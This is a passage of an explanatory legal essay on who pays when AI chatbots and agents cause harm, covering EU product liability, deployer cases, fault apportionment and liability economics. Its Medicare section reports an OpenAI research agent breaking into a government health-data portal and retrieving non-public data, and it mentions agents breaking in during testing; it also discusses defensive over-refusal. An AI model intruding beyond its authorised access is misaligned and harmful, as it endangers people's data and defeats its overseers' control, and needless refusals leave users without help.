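Judges must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The Hangzhou court excused a chatbot company partly because the company could not foresee each answer. A European developer would struggle to use that argument once a court accepted that the answer was a defect.

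Manufacturers could traditionally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left the factory. Software companies that can still supply updates lose this defence if the defect comes from the software itself, an update or the lack of a safety update. A developer can update a hosted chatbot at any time, so it remains responsible for the chatbot's safety long after launch. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

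In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, expert evidence to a committee of the German parliament, Wagner (2026) points out that two articles of the rules are inconsistent. Under one, a product that breaks safety law is defective, while under the other, courts only presume that it is, so the company can try to prove otherwise. He expects that the Court of Justice will have to resolve this.

### Which losses count

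Claimants can recover for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. The psychological harm must affect the person's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment, so ordinary distress is not enough. Diagnosed depression could qualify, so a European user with K.G.M.'s complaints about Instagram and YouTube could at least claim a type of damage that the rules cover.

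The directive also covers property damage, unless the owner uses the property only for work. It covers the destruction or corruption of data only if the owner doesn't use the data for work at all. If an AI tool deletes someone's family photographs, the manufacturer may have to pay for restoring them, but owes nothing if the owner can download them again for free. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the old €500 threshold for property damage disappears. Whether claimants also receive money for pain and suffering depends on national law.

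### Getting evidence and proving the case

A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who may read a document. They can also require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents. The rule is narrower than American discovery and doesn't give claimants a right to evidence before they sue, but it is a large change for countries where defendants have rarely had to hand over internal records.

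The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but courts will presume some of this in her favour. They presume a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes in normal use.

Once she has established a defect, courts presume that it caused the damage if this kind of defect typically does so.

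Another presumption, especially relevant to AI, applies when a claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical complexity. She then only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulties, which she can establish without explaining how the system works.

Suppose the evidence suggests a 60% chance that a missing safety check caused her injury. A court that normally requires a high degree of probability would reject her claim. With the presumption, she would win unless the company proved that the missing check did not cause the injury.

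### Defences and time limits

Besides challenging her evidence, a company can argue that the product was defective only because it complied with a legal requirement. It can also plead the "development risk" defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. For software, the test also covers knowledge that becomes available while the company still controls the product. Developers already know that chatbots give false medical answers and can test for them, so the defence looks weak in version D. Wagner knows of no German case in 40 years in which it succeeded.

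Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation also expires ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but ordinary updates do not.

### Is bad advice a defect in the software?

These rules can help the woman in version D only if the dosing advice counts as a defect in the app. The preamble excludes "information" from what counts as a product, so the content of digital files such as e-books is not covered. The chatbot's answer is information, but software generated it, so it is unclear whether the exclusion applies.

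The leading precedent concerns a health tip in an Austrian newspaper. On 31 December 2016, a regional edition of the *Kronen-Zeitung* recommended a horseradish poultice and told readers to leave it on for hours instead of two to five minutes. Courthouse News reports that one reader removed it after three hours because of a severe skin reaction and claimed €4,400. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that inaccurate health advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product, so the publisher was not liable without fault, according to the press release *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021).

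Wagner applies the judgment directly to chatbots, arguing that a developer is not liable under product law even if its chatbot harms a user's health by giving grossly wrong medical advice. The German government took a similar view of the text. The notes to the bill for the new German law, the Bundestag's *Drucksache 21/4297*, exclude information from the meaning of "software".

Wagner also thinks the exclusion is good policy, because a test for defects is a poor way to balance freedom of information against a person's reputation and privacy. That reason is more persuasive for a false accusation than for a wrong dose, where nobody's reputation is at stake. He acknowledges that one basis of *KRONE* has weakened. The judges relied heavily on the 1985 directive's not covering services, but the new directive covers digital services that a product needs in order to work. *Product Liability for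 Information products*, a comment in the European Review of Private Law, had already accepted the judgment's result but not all of its arguments.

The woman's lawyers could argue that a defect in the software caused the bad advice. The newspaper's mistake was in the column, not in the paper and ink, but a chatbot's mistake comes from the program itself, and the developer can make such mistakes rarer through training or an automatic check. The preamble also includes an expectation that companies design algorithms to prevent "hazardous product behaviour", and a chatbot's behaviour is largely writing text.

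The lawyers could add that the directive already covers some products that injure people only through information. The preamble treats the supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a component of that system, and a smoke alarm can be defective if it gives no warning.

However, navigation systems and smoke alarms have one defined job, while a general chatbot answers questions about almost anything. If every wrong sentence from a chatbot were a defect, its developer would be strictly liable for an error that would not make a publisher strictly liable if it appeared in an e-book. The legislators who excluded information from the product liability rules probably did not intend that difference.

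*KRONE* and the preamble therefore make Wagner's reading more likely for a general chatbot's ordinary answers. The opposite reading is stronger for an app sold specifically to calculate doses, because the public can expect the calculation to be safe. Software that acts on its own decision is the easiest case. heise's *Update for liability law* gives the example of an AI-controlled assistance system whose wrong decision injures someone. The agent in version E, which ordered the tablets itself, is closer to that example than the chatbot.

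In version D, the woman should probably base her claim on the missing dose check rather than on the sentence she read. A judge might see this as the same complaint reworded, which is Goldman's criticism of the *Garcia* ruling in Florida. Only the Court of Justice can settle the point for the whole EU, and it can do so only once a national court refers a case.

### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

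The directive clearly does not allow claims for pure economic loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination alone, and companies cannot claim under it at all. The woman could not use it if her AI agent emptied her bank account, nor could the doctor whom a chatbot falsely accused of selling opioids. They would have to rely on contract law, data-protection law, the DSA's compensation rule if a service has broken the DSA, or national tort law, which usually requires proof of fault.

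The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help with fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Wagner approves of the withdrawal and considers ordinary tort law the right way to protect reputation and privacy.

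The withdrawal leaves some claimants with less help than others in proving their case. If defective software ruins someone's laptop, they can ask for the company's records and rely on the new presumptions. But someone who loses their savings, or is hurt by advice that a court classes as information, has to rely on national procedure, even though the evidence they need may be just as hard to get from the company. The proposal would have only partly closed this gap, because claimants would still have had to prove fault and most general chatbots would probably not have counted as high-risk.

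### Which countries are ready

Many countries will miss the deadline. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law with less than four months to go. Twelve others had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, but that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

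Delay matters because people generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until a late country writes the directive into national law, its judges must apply the existing law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as the existing law's wording allows. A claimant there may still have to argue that software is a product, and may not get the new presumptions.

The directive mostly forbids countries from setting stricter or more lenient rules, but some differences remain. Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the development risk defence, which the directive permits, and Hungary restricts it for medicines. Denmark plans to keep its fault-based rules for distributors, which require a distributor to prove that it did not make the product dangerous.

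The difference most relevant to AI is in the presumption for complex cases. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, report that the Finnish and Swedish proposals drop the word "excessive" from "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier for claimants there to use. The directive does not expressly allow this change, so a company that loses such a case could argue that the national rule breaches EU law.

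## When an AI agent acts: dividing responsibility among developer, deployer and user

In version E of the painkiller case, the agent not only gave advice but also chose a dose, ordered the tablets and set the reminders. Several companies and people may have contributed to these actions, so a court must decide who is legally responsible for them and how to divide the loss.

### Why immunity for publishing rarely helps

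Section 230 offers little protection here, because ordering tablets isn't publishing and the company's own software placed the order. It would also offer little protection if a fraudster's web page misled the agent into sending money. The company might argue that someone else wrote the page, but the customer would be suing over the payment, which the company could have prevented without editing the page. Free speech is an equally poor defence for making a purchase or deleting a file. The distinction between actions and speech is less clear when agents send emails or publish posts, because defamation law still applies to a false accusation in an agent's email.

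An agent can also harm people who have never used it. The shooting cases allege that a chatbot can too, but a person carried out those attacks. An agent can delete a stranger's records without anyone deciding that it should. The stranger accepted no terms of use, read no warning and made no choice that a defendant could blame.

Claimants can still sue under product liability law, though the same disputes arise over what counts as a product and a defect. They can also use contract law, the law on careless statements or computer-misuse law, or argue by analogy from the rules on employers and supervisors.

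### Statements and purchases

The best-known early ruling against a deployer involved a few hundred dollars. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that travellers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. But according to another page of the site, which the chatbot linked to, the airline gave no such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

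In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline had in effect argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

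The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. The tribunal therefore didn't hold that a chatbot can make a binding promise, an idea the Hangzhou court rejected in Liang's case. Moffatt had also relied on the answer when paying for a ticket, while Liang couldn't prove any loss. The Moffatt decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal didn't consider whether the chatbot's developer shared the blame.

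American law is clearer about purchases. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, software can form a contract for the person using it even if no human reviews the terms. So the woman in version E would probably owe the pharmacy for the tablets.

Contract disputes are harder when they depend on what somebody knew. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a glitch let a trading program sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether the program's owner had knowingly exploited a mistake, Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. That test works for software that follows fixed rules, but nobody specifies in advance how an agent based on a language model will bargain.

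### Borrowing the rules for employees

An employer must pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. An AI agent cannot be an employee, or even an agent in the legal sense, because it isn't a legal person. Agency law instead treats programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", as Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*.

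Judges could still apply the employer's rule by analogy. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers the policy reason that a company should not reduce its liability by giving an employee's job to software. The analogy has two weaknesses. One is that a company could compare an agent that exceeded its instructions to an employee who left the job to run a private errand, for which employers are usually not liable. This exception should seldom apply to software, which has no private purposes. If it departs from its task, the cause lies in its training, its instructions or the access that somebody gave it. The other weakness is that the rule reaches the deployer but not clearly the developer, whose training choices may matter more, as Hilbert notes.

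In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday replied that it was not his employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main discrimination claims proceed because the federal employment statutes also cover an employer's agents. Mobley alleges that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday, whose tools recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of mechanically applying the employers' criteria.

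In Mobley v. Workday, Judge Lin treated Workday as an agent of the employers using its software and refused to dismiss the claims against it. She did not find Workday liable, so Hilbert is wrong to describe the case as one in which a company was held liable as a principal. Lin's reasoning depends on statutes that mention agents, so it doesn't automatically extend to an injury claim. It does show that a supplier takes on more risk when its software makes a customer's decisions than when it only stores the customer's data.

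Liability for negligent supervision requires proof of fault but can apply to any company that could have intervened. Hilbert compares the duty to that of parents who must act once they learn that their child is bullying someone online. For an AI agent, supervision could mean spending limits, human approval for risky steps, and someone to read the alerts. A deployer that had already seen its agent order the wrong medicine would find a second such mistake much harder to defend.

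Judges would still need a way to assess conduct that no person chose. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a market report and an AI system that responds by creating further agents, which copy protected material on a large scale. The user wanted only a report, and the developer can say that it built a general-purpose tool. The paper proposes using the system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. Its pursuit of goals would serve as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for care. Safety design is the most useful of the three because a company chooses its safeguards. Goal pursuit is riskier to rely on because software can pursue a goal that nobody at the company intended.

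### California's ban on blaming the machine

Under a California statute, AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law doesn't create a new claim or impose strict liability. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or say that somebody else was more at fault. A developer may tell a jury that no reasonable company would have predicted what its agent did, but not that the agent's independence excuses the company. Jurors may find these two arguments hard to tell apart, so the law's effect will depend largely on how firmly judges enforce the ban on the second.

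### Who entered Amazon's store?

The question of who acted is plainest in computer-misuse law. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a customer. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and in March 2026 a trial judge barred the assistant from the site.

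The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August 2026. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges wrote that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". On the evidence before them, the shopper was the one who accessed Amazon, since she ran the browser on her own machine. Perplexity received screenshots and sent the assistant instructions, but that alone did not mean it had accessed Amazon's computers. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

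Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the decision may give AI developers some protection, but that protection is limited. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the judges' statement that they were not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims". The judges also left open whether a company with more control over its agent might count as the one gaining entry.

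The ruling may leave users more exposed to liability. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* argues that liability has moved rather than vanished, because website owners who object to AI agents now know whom to pursue. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress meant to make criminals of shoppers who use AI agents, but said Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. Shoppers who have never read those terms could face a breach-of-contract claim, although Amazon would risk a public backlash by suing them.

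Wu objects that the answer should not depend on where the software runs, since many agents now run on the provider's servers. He would ask whom the agent was acting for. The provider would share the user's permission to enter a site unless it used the visit for its own purposes, such as a separate commercial project. The test is sensible for shopping, but it gives no clear answer when an agent does something that neither the user nor the provider wanted.

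### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body.

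Medicare manages the data of more than 27 million people, according to VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026). OpenAI told officials it had found no evidence of access to patient records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had reached personal information.

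| Party | What it controlled | What it knew |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model, its safeguards, its task and the monitoring | Had recorded the breach by 12 August; emailed Services Australia on 10 September |
| Services Australia, which runs Medicare | The portal's security and the inbox for security reports | Saw the email on 11 September; confirmed the weakness on 15 September |
| Patients | Nothing | Nothing until the government announced the breach in late September |

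OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so it cannot blame anyone else in the chain. In a negligence claim, Services Australia could point to the missing safeguards and argue that the earlier failed attempt was a warning, which good monitoring might have caught. OpenAI could reply that the portal was insecure. That would not excuse the intrusion, but a court might reduce the agency's damages if its own security had been careless.

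Those damages would mostly be the cost of investigating and repairing the portal. Patients would have little to claim if the agent never reached their records. OpenAI's email came 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its staff had recorded it. If a criminal had used the same weakness during those last 29 days, the delay could have mattered more, because the victims could have argued that OpenAI's silence was a separate act of carelessness.

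Some want OpenAI prosecuted, as the title of Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) indicates. Australian prosecutors would generally have to prove that the access was intentional and that the defendant knew it was unauthorised. A company can have the necessary intent if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, but that is hard to show when no employee appears to have chosen the target.

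Techdirt discusses a similar obstacle in the United States, where the hacking law also requires intentional access. Break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents during testing became public there in the summer. A company whose agent broke in during testing could not use Perplexity's defence, because no outside customer was directing the software. Techdirt compares the Amazon ruling with the case of Robert Morris, whom a jury convicted over a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. Like an AI agent, the worm was not a person, but Morris had released it and nobody else was involved.

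### Dividing a $1 million loss

Commercial agents often involve a separate developer, deployer and user. Suppose one company develops a model, another deploys it as a building-management service, and a landlord tells the agent to cut a building's energy bill. The agent switches off the fans in the underground garage, and exhaust fumes injure a visitor, causing $1 million in losses. A jury finds that the developer tested the model poorly, that the deployer let the agent control safety equipment without human approval, and that the landlord ignored an alert.

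Under *several* liability, each defendant pays only its own share. If the jury assigns 20% of the fault to the developer, 50% to the deployer and 30% to the landlord, they pay $200,000, $500,000 and $300,000. Under *joint and several* liability, the visitor can collect the full $1 million from any one of them, and any defendant that pays more than its share can seek repayment from the others. In California negligence cases, defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only severally liable for pain and suffering.

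The visitor receives $1 million under every rule if all three can pay. The table shows what she receives if the deployer is bankrupt and pays nothing, assuming that $600,000 of her loss is economic.

| Fault of developer / deployer / user | Several | California's mixture | Joint and several |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 30% / 10% | $700,000 | $880,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 20% / 50% / 30% | $500,000 | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |
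| 5% / 80% / 15% | $200,000 | $680,000 | $1,000,000 |

Under several liability, the visitor bears the bankrupt company's share of the loss. Under joint liability the other defendants bear it, and Nguyen and colleagues report that American law usually divides it between them in proportion to their fault. With the percentages in the last row, the developer would pay $250,000 and the landlord $750,000. If the landlord were bankrupt too, the developer would pay the whole $1 million for 5% of the fault. That seems harsh, but several liability would leave most of the loss with a visitor who did nothing wrong.

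Many states compromise by making a defendant jointly liable only above a certain share of the fault. In Pennsylvania the threshold is 60%. Nguyen and colleagues describe a case there in which a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, which put the employer over the threshold at 64%. If judges treated an AI agent like an employee, they could add the agent's share of the fault to its deployer's in the same way.

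The visitor's own carelessness would reduce her award, as it would for the woman in version D. She would recover nothing in the few states that still follow contributory negligence, even if she were only 10% at fault for walking past a warning barrier.

Legislators are choosing different rules for AI liability. The EU's product liability directive imposes joint liability, while a 2026 Colorado law divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only in certain discrimination suits.

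### Where jurors move the software's share

These calculations assume that jurors assign all the fault to people and companies, but some would rather blame the software. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that blame in an experiment with 199 Americans recruited online. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, which concerned a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deleted a business's data.

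Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault among the other three. In a third round, participants learned a rule about compensation and saw on a live calculator how their percentages affected the payout.

Of the 190 people who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system at least once, in a total of 97 judgements. In 71 of those judgements (73%), the share of fault assigned to the victim, the user or both rose noticeably when the AI system was no longer an option, so the deployer did not take on all the fault previously given to the AI system.

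The 73% figure partly reflects arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. Three participants began with the same division: victim 10%, deployer 40%, user 35% and AI system 15%. When the AI system was removed, one moved its whole 15% to the deployer. Another scaled up the remaining shares, giving the victim 12%. The third gave the victim 25%, the deployer 30% and the user 45%, which lowered the deployer's share. If the loss were $1 million and everyone could pay, the victim would receive $900,000, $880,000 and $750,000 respectively. After allowing for scaling, the researchers still found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgements (27%).

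AB 316 stops defendants from encouraging jurors to blame the machine, but jurors can still do so unprompted. The researchers therefore suggest making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable, so that victims can collect from the deployer even if jurors blame the user. They found little sign that jurors would invent fault to trigger such a rule. Learning about a compensation threshold led participants to cross it in only 10 of 258 judgements, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not been told of one. The proposal wouldn't help when blame moves to the victim alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgements.

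The experiment is a limited guide to real trials. Every participant was told that the AI system could not bear fault, so there was no comparison group to show how many would have changed their percentages just because they were asked again. Participants also heard no witnesses and did not deliberate. The study treated the developer and the deployer as one party, so it cannot show how jurors would choose between them.

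### Contracts between developers and deployers

Nguyen and colleagues left the developer out because they expect the two companies to settle their shares by contract. Standard terms for business customers often cap what the developer owes at the fees paid over a recent period and make the deployer reimburse the developer for certain claims. If the building-management company pays $30,000 a year for its model and has to pay the visitor $500,000, it might recover at most $30,000 from the developer, even if the harm began with a flaw in the model.

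The visitor signed nothing, so these terms don't reduce what she can claim from either company. The deployer's promise to reimburse the developer is worth little if the deployer is bankrupt, which is when joint liability costs the developer most.

Shifting the loss to the deployer makes sense for risks the deployer controls, such as whether the agent may switch off safety equipment. It makes less sense for a flaw in the model that only the developer can find and fix, because a developer that passes on the cost has less reason to look for the flaw. Two large companies can negotiate over who bears the loss, but a small start-up usually has to accept the developer's terms or do without the model. The EU directive allows a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product to agree not to reclaim compensation from that firm.

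### Developers who cannot see what happens

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make the model work, so anyone can download it, alter it and run it on their own computers. The developer can't read the prompts, block a dangerous user or force anyone to install a correction. It also usually lacks logs like those in which OpenAI discovered a breach in August.

Hilbert would reduce a developer's share of responsibility when somebody downstream removes its safeguards, and would let adequate warnings shift responsibility towards deployers and users. The reduction is fair if the building-management company had removed a restriction on disabling safety equipment. But if developers know that users routinely remove such restrictions, the removal is foreseeable, and a careful developer would test the model without them before release. Warnings are also a weaker reason to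 shift responsibility when the victim is a bystander, who will never see them.

A court could therefore judge an open-weight developer mainly on its decision to release the model, considering what the tests had shown, which alterations the developer could expect, and what it told people who downloaded the model. The developer would not be careless for failing to monitor later use, since monitoring is impossible, but publishing a model to avoid that duty should not improve its position. The court could still expect it to publish a warning or a corrected version when somebody reports a serious danger.

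Joint liability is especially risky for these developers because the person who ran the agent may be anonymous or have no money, which would leave the developer as the only defendant able to pay. A large company can plan for that, but a university laboratory that could owe all the damages for 5% of the fault might stop releasing its models, even to researchers who use them to find safety flaws.

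## Choosing a liability rule for each kind of output

Statutes and precedents leave open many questions about chatbots and agents, so judges and legislators still have to choose a liability rule from six main options.

Under full immunity, the company never pays, as under a broad reading of Section 230. Under liability after notice, it pays only if it ignored a valid complaint. Negligence works as in ordinary tort law. Strict liability here covers any harm the system causes and, unlike the EU's product liability directive, doesn't require proof of a defect. Supervised risk duties work like those in the EU's Digital Services Act. A conditional safe harbour gives immunity to developers that meet a stated standard.

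| Rule | Deterrence | Compensation | Cost of proof | Lawful speech and useful answers | Small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Only from customers and bad publicity | None from the company | Very low; judges dismiss early | Least pressure to delete or refuse | Safest |
| Liability after notice | Begins with the first complaint | Later victims only | Low; was there a valid notice? | Pressure to delete whatever people complain about | Need staff to handle complaints |
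| Negligence | Covers precautions a court can identify | Only if the company was careless | High; experts and internal records | Some defensive refusals | A lawsuit is costly even for a careful firm |
| Strict liability | Also covers hidden precautions and the scale of use | Broadest, if the company can pay | Lower per claim, but the victim must still prove cause | Strong pressure to refuse | Need insurance |
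| Supervised risk duties | Depends on the regulator | None directly | Falls on the regulator and the company | Depends on which risks the law names | Light if limited to the largest firms |
| Conditional safe harbour | Stops at the standard | None if the company met it | Low if the standard is clear | Less reason to refuse | Paperwork weighs more on them |

Shavell's survey of the economics of tort law, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), cites estimates that legal and administrative costs are at least as much as victims receive. Strict liability brings more claims than negligence, but each claim costs less to resolve because nobody has to argue about what a careful company would have done, so Shavell finds no clear answer about which rule costs more overall.

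### Hand's formula and two safeguards

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a shipping accident. In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted its mooring lines. A tanker's propeller tore a hole in the barge, and it sank with its cargo. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat with their pumps, but nobody noticed the leak because the owner's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the barge broke loose. Judge Learned Hand held in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) that the owner had also been careless and had to bear part of the loss.

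Hand considered the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). A precaution is required when B is less than P × L, meaning that its burden is smaller than the expected harm it prevents.

Suppose a chatbot's wrong medical answers cause $40 million of harm a year. (These figures are invented.) An automatic dose check would cost $20 million a year and prevent $30 million of the harm. Having pharmacists review every medical answer would cost another $50 million and prevent the remaining $10 million. Under Hand's formula, the developer must add the dose check, because it costs less than the harm it prevents, but doesn't have to add the pharmacist review, which costs more than the harm it prevents.

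| Rule | What the developer buys | What it spends on safety | What it pays victims | What victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Nothing, unless customers insist | $0 | $0 | $40 million |
| Negligence | The dose check | $20 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Strict liability | The dose check | $20 million | $10 million | $0 |

Strict liability doesn't make the developer hire the pharmacists either, since paying the last $10 million in damages costs less than preventing the harm. The two rules produce the same precautions in this case and differ only in who bears the remaining loss. Injured users or their health insurers bear it under negligence, while under strict liability the developer bears it and can spread it across its subscribers.

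Negligence and strict liability also lead to different precautions if a court can't see everything the developer could do to prevent harm. Suppose the developer's engineers know that a $2 million change to the training data would prevent $6 million of the remaining harm, but no outside expert has thought of it. A negligence claimant could not point to the missing change, so the developer could skip it without being found negligent. Under strict liability, the developer would save $4 million by making the change. Weil (2024) relies on this point in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, and in Weil's view only strict liability gives developers an incentive to look beyond established practice.

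### Shavell and the amount of activity

A careful driver who covers 50,000 miles a year will cause more accidents than an equally careful one who covers 5,000. Negligence law doesn't account for that difference, as Weil's road-accident comparison illustrates. In Shavell's analysis, *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), both rules can induce people to take the right amount of care, but under negligence a careful person pays nothing for the harm that remains, and so does too much of the risky activity. Under strict liability, the driver pays for that harm, so the expected cost to the driver rises with every mile.

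A developer's activity is offering the chatbot at all, or offering it for medical questions. Suppose the medical service earns $25 million a year before safety costs and damages. Under negligence, the developer spends $20 million on the dose check and keeps $5 million. Under strict liability, it also pays $10 million in damages, so it loses $5 million. It will then withdraw the service, raise the price or limit it to safer questions.

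If the service is worth only $25 million in total, it should be withdrawn, because it costs society $30 million in safeguards and injuries. But if users gain another $15 million that the developer cannot collect in its prices, for instance by avoiding needless doctor visits, the service is worth $40 million, and strict liability would shut down a service worth more than it costs. This is Ramakrishnan's objection, and it depends on the size of the uncollected benefit.

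Liability also matters less when customers can judge how dangerous a product is. Shavell shows that if buyers know each firm's accident rate, they will pay less for a dangerous product, so the firm has a reason to make it safer even if it is immune from liability. But few people can compare how often two chatbots get a drug dose wrong. Someone injured by another person's AI agent isn't a customer, so this price pressure doesn't protect them.

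### What a refused answer costs

The dose check will sometimes block a correct answer. Suppose these wrong refusals cost users $12 million a year in delayed treatment and wasted time. The check's total cost is then $32 million, more than the $30 million of harm it prevents, so under Hand's formula the developer should leave it out until engineers make it more accurate.

Strict liability can give the developer the opposite incentive. The developer spends $20 million on the check to avoid $30 million in damages, while the users it turns away bear the $12 million loss and can rarely sue over an answer they never received. If refusals also cost the developer more than $10 million in cancelled subscriptions, it will leave out the check. Competition therefore gives developers some reason to keep providing useful answers, especially in a paid service whose customers can easily switch.

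Negligence handles this better in principle, because a court can count the lost answers as part of the burden of precaution. But the court hears from the injured person, not from the people who went without an answer. Shavell also shows that when courts may misjudge how careful a company was, the company will often take more care than the law requires. A chatbot developer can easily do that by refusing more questions. To avoid this, a judge should insist on evidence about wrong refusals as well as wrong answers.

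### Harm larger than the company

Hand's formula works as an incentive only if the company can pay the damages. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, so the expected harm is $100 million. If a $30 million safeguard would halve that chance, the developer should buy it, because it would prevent $50 million of expected harm.

If the developer has only $4 billion, it can't lose more than that. Under strict liability, the safeguard cuts its expected payments from $40 million to $20 million, which doesn't justify spending $30 million. Under negligence, buying the safeguard frees it from liability altogether, saving $40 million in expected payments. Shavell identifies this as an advantage of negligence, since a firm with limited assets may still take due care if doing so removes its liability. But a developer with $2 billion would skip the safeguard under both rules.

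Legislators could require developers to carry insurance. If this developer had to insure against the full $10 billion, and the insurer could check its safeguards, a fair premium would fall from $100 million to $50 million once the developer bought the safeguard, so the safeguard would be worth its $30 million price. But if the insurer could not tell whether the safeguard was there, it would charge the same premium either way. Shavell warns that compulsory insurance then makes incentives worse, since the developer no longer risks even its own assets.

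CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) suggests that insurers are closer to the second situation. They often can't tell which models their business customers use or whether the promised controls exist. More than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from policies, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, which is small compared with the losses these proposals are meant to address.

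Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, replies that insurers have priced new dangers before, including satellite launches and nuclear reactors that had never melted down. They could hire the same specialists as any auditor and charge more when a developer refuses inspection. The Institute for Law & AI adds that safety research also benefits a developer's competitors, so no single company does enough of it, and that insurers are often better placed to provide such shared goods. These are good reasons to expect an insurance market to develop, but if a legislature required high coverage before one existed, only the richest developers might be able to stay in business.

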